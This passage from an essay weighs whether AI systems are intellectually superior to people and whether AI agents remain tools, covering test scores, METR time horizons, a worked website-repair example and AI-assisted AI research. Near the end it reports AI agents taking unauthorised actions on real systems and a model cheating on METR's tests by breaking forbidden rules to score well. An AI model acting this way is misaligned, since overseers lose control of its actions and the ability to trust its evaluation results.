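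It seems better to give each side its usual tools, unless a tool does what the test is supposed to measure. A calculator would spoil a test of mental arithmetic for a person or a machine, but it hardly matters in a test of finding a new proof.

Under this rule, a mathematician can use language models, since they are now among her usual tools. If she can use Astra, she needn't do worse than Astra, because she can always copy its answer. The contest then measures only what she adds, as in freestyle chess. To find out whether Astra is superior to her, we would have to take away that one tool.

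### One general ability or many

Mitchell says that people who are good at one task are usually good at similar ones, while language models' abilities are uneven. This resembles Kelly's objection that intelligence has too many dimensions to rank. But Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a strong general pattern in an analysis of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 tests. Among the 19 models with complete results on five central tests, a model that did better than others on one test nearly always did better on the rest. A single factor explained 90% of the variation in their scores, compared with the usual 40–60% for people.

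Krakauer's factor is compatible with the unevenness Mitchell describes, because the factor concerns differences between models and the unevenness is within each one. If three models scored 90, 95 and 99 on hard mathematics, and 30, 35 and 39 on questions with irrelevant details, the two sets of scores would be perfectly correlated, yet every model would be much worse at the second task.

The factor may also arise simply because later models, trained with more computing power and data, are better at almost everything, and because companies train similar networks on similar text. Krakauer found that the factor became weaker after September 2024, when developers began to specialise in models that reason at length. It then explained only 64% of the variation on four tests, but he had just four models from that period, so this figure could easily change with more data.

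### What the critics deny

Mitchell's main criticism is that test scores exaggerate what models can do outside the tests. Better evidence from ordinary work could prove her wrong. Other critics would object even if the scores were entirely reliable.

The linguist Emily Bender objects to the term "artificial intelligence". In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she argues that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that its inventors chose it to sell a research proposal. The term now covers chess programs, translation software, face recognition and systems that predict the shapes of proteins. Using one name for them suggests a single thing that can learn flexibly, but they are separate systems, each built for a purpose.

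This is a good warning against combining AlphaZero's skill at chess with another program's skill at biology and concluding that "AI" can do both. It is less convincing as an objection to language models, because one trained network can translate, write programs and do mathematics. Bender could say that its makers trained it for each of these tasks, but people are also taught to do them.

Bender also disputes that test scores show abilities such as reasoning. She suggests that a language model only reproduces patterns in how words follow each other, and that the people who test it read reasoning into the output. This may well explain why ELIZA impressed its users, but it doesn't explain a new proof in Lean, because a program checks the proof without relying on human interpretation. Bender could still deny that the model reasoned its way to the proof. In that case her objection concerns understanding,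 and she has to allow that patterns of words can be enough to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) accepts that machines can be faster and more accurate than people, but objects to calling them "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. She thinks that the word makes us forget what we value about being human, and that the most ordinary person does vastly more than the most powerful AI system.

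Vallor is right that solving problems is only part of being human. A machine could outperform us at every intellectual task and still feel no joy or love, and it would be strange to call it better than us without qualification. But the question here is only about *intellectual* superiority, and we can call Einstein a great physicist without showing that he was kind. Moral judgement is a harder case because it is partly intellectual, so a machine that was consistently foolish about right and wrong would lack something important intellectually. Vallor also says that AI systems have no consciousness at all, a claim that no test score could confirm or refute.

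An article in The Conversation from February 2026 argues that comparing an AI with an individual is a category error because human intelligence is social and collective. Even the most brilliant scientist relies on a shared language, inherited methods and the criticism of colleagues, while AI systems, according to the article, process information in isolation. Mitchell describes a related view that language models are a cultural technology which, like writing or the library, gives people access to what others have learned.

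Both views emphasize how much a language model depends on people, since it learned from the writing of millions of them. But if human intelligence belongs only to the group, no individual has it either, and a machine could be far superior to every person without being superior to "humans". It is also out of date to describe AI systems as isolated, since several agents in AlphaProof Nexus worked on the same problems.

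The Erdős problems come close to the comparison called for in The Conversation. Any mathematician could have tried them, using everyone else's published work, and nobody had solved any of the 68 on Bloom's list when Astra settled two. Astra relied on published work too, since it could consult a collection of 476,000 mathematical papers. But it also produced proofs, which a library holding many of the same papers does not do.

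## AI agents that work without step-by-step direction

The models that attempted Bloom's Erdős problems worked without being told what to try next. A language model can't do this alone, because it only turns one piece of text into another. To make it an agent, programmers give it a goal, some tools and a loop in which it acts, reads the result and chooses its next step.

### A repair to a shop's website

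Suppose a shop's website charges a customer £32 for a £50 order with a 20% discount code, when it should charge £40. The owner describes the fault to an AI agent and asks for a repair that doesn't break anything else. The harness sends her request to the model with a list of the available actions, which are searching the files, reading a file, changing a file and running the shop's tests. The work might then go like this:

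1. The model requests a search for the word "discount". The harness runs the search and reports that two files contain it.
2. The model requests both files. Each of them takes off 20%, so the customer gets the discount twice (50 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32).
3. The model deletes the calculation in the second file and runs the tests. One of the 42 tests fails, because orders for gift cards never pass through the first file and now get no discount at all.
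4. The model restores the calculation for gift cards only and runs the tests again. All 42 pass.
5. The model writes a summary and requests no further action, so the harness stops.

The harness only sends the model everything that has happened so far, carries out the action that comes back, adds the result and repeats. The program for 6 times 7 also had a loop, but its programmer had specified every operation inside it. In this repair, the model selected a step that nobody had specified, treating gift cards separately, after a test result that the owner never saw.

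It was still the owner who noticed the fault, knew that £40 was the right price and wanted it fixed. Earlier programmers wrote the 42 tests, and somebody decided which actions the agent could take. If none of the tests had covered gift cards, the agent might well have stopped at step 3 and left the shop with a new fault. The owner also has to decide whether to put the repaired version on her website.

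### How METR measures a time horizon

Agents can now do much longer jobs than this one. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

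1. People skilled in programming, machine learning or computer security attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people need one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
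4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve has the form p = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

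The name "time horizon" is slightly misleading, because the metric measures how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long it can work alone. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* blurs the distinction between difficulty and working time when it reports METR's finding that a model "could work for" at least 16 hours.

An agent can succeed every time at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail every time at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

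### From minutes to hours

The table gives 50% time horizons for six models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) provides the first four, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) provides the figure for Opus 4.6. METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
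| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | too long to measure reliably |

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its time horizon figures for recent models by up to 20%. The January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are therefore probably somewhat high, though even a 20% cut would leave Opus 4.5 above four hours. The time horizon of the best models has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but in METR's January figures the doubling time since 2024 is only 89 days.

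METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In January, its collection of 228 tasks included 31 that take people eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those. The best models also succeed at nearly every task in the collection, so there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which their success rate falls to 50%.

The growth surprised even people who follow it closely. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave an 80% chance that it would exceed 15 hours. Mythos Preview passed 15 hours by May.

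*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to recover from mistakes. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from an error, it has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps (0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5). At 99.5% per step, it has an even chance at 138 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length of the task, though the difference is hard to notice in a single step. This gives the improvement argument some of what Moravec's forecast lacked, because it explains how small improvements in reliability can greatly increase what a machine does without help.

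It is less clear that each doubling is an equal achievement. A task's difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with the time it takes a human, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026). Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes only the early progress look less impressive.

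### Whether the loop is the "something else"

According to the weak form of the tool argument, a tool becomes an agent only after something is added to it. The loop seems to be such an addition, because it is a new procedure rather than an increase in speed or size, and without it a language model can suggest a repair but can't test one. The robotic mower's sensors and program were the same kind of addition.

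But the loop doesn't explain the rise from minutes to hours. In January 2026, METR compared five models on the same tasks with two different sets of testing software. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had a horizon of 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 with the new. Opus 4.5 had horizons of 289 and 270 minutes. Changing the software never altered a model's horizon by much more than half, while replacing GPT-4o with Opus 4.5 increased it more than thirtyfold with either set. Both sets contained a loop, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of adding one, but it suggests that once there is a loop, most of the further gain comes from a better model.

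The loop is also of little use to a weak model. METR didn't retest GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly because its tool-handling software would have needed significant changes to work with them. Developers now train models on tasks that involve running programs and reading the results, so some of the ability to act comes from the network itself.

The weak form therefore survives, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because the "something else" that turned a language model into an agent was a loop, a simple and familiar kind of program. A loop alone isn't enough for a superior agent, since a thermostat has one too. But the rest of the improvement came from making and training better networks, and defenders of the weak form still have to say whether that counts as more of the same.

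### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. The people METR times are also new to the project, and someone who already knew it might finish much sooner.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam compares such measurements with work inside AI companies. He finds that AI systems succeed at real tasks 80% of the time only when the task would take a person about nine minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to 16 minutes to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

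Part of the gap comes from whom METR timed. Naam mentions that an expert might be up to ten times faster than METR's generally skilled programmers, but even a full tenfold difference would leave the chart's estimates three or four times too long. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would close in under two years if performance on ordinary work improved as fast as METR's scores have. But Naam finds that performance on OpenAI's internal tasks improved much more slowly between June and October 2026.

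In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

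These tasks require judging what is worth doing, which the shop owner did for her agent before it started. Agents can't yet be relied on to make that judgment, even if they could finish a day's programming. The difficulty may be temporary, because developers have improved models most on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and they are looking for ways to train them on other tasks.

### AI systems that help to build AI

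If agents could do AI research, they could help make better agents, as in I. J. Good's argument about machines that design machines. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, its family of AI models, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. That figure was for August, up from under 1% in February.

People still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and a model may be a poor judge of a similar model's work because they could both overlook the same mistakes. The share of work Claude led also doesn't measure how important that work was, since an agent could lead a hundred routine experiments while a person made the one decision that mattered.

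Agents do better on some research tasks than on others. In one test, a model has to reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its analysis. *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve fifteen months later. This task has a definite answer, unlike the open-ended NeurIPS questions that agents handled badly.

METR examined Anthropic's progress from inside the company over about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of test scores (uncertainty range 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause and judged that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Employees who used the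 most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* mentions Amdahl's law, which offers one explanation for how people could be 12 times as productive while progress only doubled. If AI makes a fraction f of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes 1/(1 − f + f/12) times faster. If f is 0.52, that is about 1.9 times faster. Even if AI did that 52% instantly, the whole job would go only about 2.1 times faster, because the other 48% would take as long as before. At Anthropic, the slow part already includes people checking the code that AI writes.

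This calculation is only an illustration, because the 12 comes from informal polls, and because test scores don't measure an amount of work. The employees may also have overestimated. In a study that Naam cites, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question METR's independence because it can do such studies only with the company's cooperation. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to appear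 successful. But METR concluded that the company's own public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, so we can't assume that everyone involved was exaggerating.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's view that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change soon. The company considers three possible futures, in which the trend stalls, people keep setting the direction while AI does most of the work, or AI systems develop their own successors. It thinks the second best describes its present course. Good's argument holds only if the human share of the work keeps shrinking, because otherwise the speed of people will limit how fast the machines improve.

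### Whether an agent is still a tool

The historian Yuval Noah Harari said in a television interview that AI is an agent, not a tool. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025), published by the Oxford Internet Institute, rejects this. Margaryan argues that an agent must act with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness (roughly, regulating its own behaviour) and self-reflexivity (examining itself), and that machines currently lack these abilities. In her view, the people who design and control the machines are the real agents, and calling AI a collaborator wrongly puts people and machines on the same level.

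Whether this is right depends on how strictly these terms are defined. In the website repair, the model chose steps for their expected results and changed course after a failed test. If that is enough for forethought and self-reactiveness, it had a little of both, but if forethought means imagining a future that one cares about, nothing in the repair shows it. Self-reflexivity is harder to judge. A model can criticize its own earlier answer, but it could do the same with anyone else's, so the criticism doesn't establish that the model has examined itself in the way a person can.

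Margaryan says that machines are not *currently* capable of agency, so she doesn't need the strong form of the tool argument. Her essay also recommends that AI remain under human control and serve human purposes. We can accept that advice and still think that a machine selects its own steps, just as a guide dog serves its owner's purposes but chooses a way around a hole in the pavement.

The word "tool" is no clearer than "agent". The pseudonymous blogger Hilarius Bookbinder points out in *Is AI a tool or are you?* that Aristotle counted people among tools. In Aristotle's example, a helmsman's rudder is a lifeless tool and his look-out is a living one. The look-out may be cleverer than the helmsman he serves.

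Hilarius Bookbinder suggests that a tool must increase its user's ability to act. A rake qualifies because the person using it still clears the leaves, only faster. By this test, the same AI system can be a tool for one person and not for another. It is a tool for a programmer who understands her website and uses AI to save an afternoon, but not for a student who hands in an AI-written essay and can't remember what it argued, because the student is no longer doing the writing.

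He adds that such users become tools of the AI, which "uses" people to evolve, much as nests could be said to use birds to make more nests. He accepts that the AI need not intend this. The comparison may describe how technology spreads, but it is no reason to think that a nest or an AI system has purposes.

### Who is responsible

Halpern also argues that a robot is never to blame for the harm it does, because its program caused the harm, whether or not the programmer intended it. If anyone is responsible, he says, it is the programmer or the commander who sent the robot into a situation that called for common sense. He worries that people who blame robots will let the real culprits escape.

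Holding people responsible for what a robot does is sensible, but it doesn't show that the robot made no choice. If a dog bites a visitor, the owner pays, even though the dog chose whom to bite and when. We hold the owner responsible because he understands the danger and could have prevented it. By the same reasoning, a company can be fully responsible when its AI agent damages a customer's files, even if nobody there chose or foresaw the particular steps the agent took.

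Halpern himself says that complex processes often make it hard to blame any one person. If the repair had broken the gift cards, the fault might lie with the model's developer, the maker of the harness, the programmer who wrote too few tests or the owner who accepted the change. Blaming the agent wouldn't help the customer, because an agent can't pay compensation. But we can't conclude from this what sort of thing an agent is.

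### Karnofsky's tool AI and Gwern's reply

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that people could build even very capable AI as a tool rather than an agent. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it, but doesn't drive the car. Both kinds of AI would calculate the best action, but an agent would carry it out, while a tool would explain it and leave the decision to the user. Karnofsky thought building tools would avoid much of the danger that other writers expected from advanced AI.

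In the website example, such a tool would have shown the owner the two discount calculations and recommended deleting one. She would then have made the change, run the tests, reported that the gift cards had failed and waited for another recommendation.

Gwern Branwen replied in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that competition favours agents for two reasons. Having a person approve every step is slow and expensive, so a company that stops doing it will tend to beat one that doesn't. Acting also makes a system better at thinking, because an agent can choose which information to collect, which experiment to run and how long to spend on each part of a problem. The website agent, for example, found out about the gift cards only because it could run the tests.

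Events since then have mostly supported Gwern's argument. Companies first offered language models that answered questions, then let them use tools and work in loops because customers wanted finished work. When human code review becomes the slowest part of a project, as it has at Anthropic, managers with deadlines have a reason to review less.

But Gwern's argument is about what people are likely to build, while Karnofsky's was about what they could build. Competition doesn't make a tool impossible, though rules may be needed to keep it in use. Many arrangements also fall between a tool and a fully autonomous agent. For example, an agent might freely repair a copy of the website but need the owner's permission to change the real one. Bruiger suspects that the margin between a very capable tool and a truly autonomous system is narrow and unstable. People are now trying to work within that margin,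 and nobody yet knows how stable it is.

### Acting without instructions

According to The Indian Express, AI agents took unauthorised actions on real computer systems in several widely reported incidents during 2026. The agents didn't need direction at each step, and the people in charge didn't want the result. The claim that such a system does only what its user asks is therefore no longer accurate. Lovelace's phrase now applies only in the loose sense that people start the system.

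Disobedience alone isn't evidence of a purpose. A car with faulty brakes also fails to do what its driver wants, but it has no purpose. An agent differs because its steps can be well chosen for reaching some result. When they are, we have to ask where the goal of reaching that result came from.

METR (2026) found a milder example when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts that broke the rules. People had set the goal of completing the task, and training had rewarded success on similar tasks. The agent found a way to score well that its testers had forbidden. It acted independently of their instructions about how to do the task, but still pursued something close to the goal they had given it.

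An agent that pursued the same aim through many unrelated tasks, when its user hadn't asked for it and training hadn't rewarded it, would be stronger evidence of a separate purpose. Even then, people would disagree about how to interpret its behavior. By Pinker's standard, even a thermostat has a trace of purpose, so the website agent has a purpose while it works. Bruiger would ask whether anything matters to the system itself, as food and safety matter to an animal.

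An agent's goals could be its own even if they came from outside. People didn't choose to feel hunger or to care about their children, but nobody concludes that those purposes belong to natural selection instead. A better reason to doubt that the website agent's goal is its own is that the goal lasts only as long as the job. Once all 42 tests pass, the harness stops, and the agent does nothing unless somebody gives it another task.
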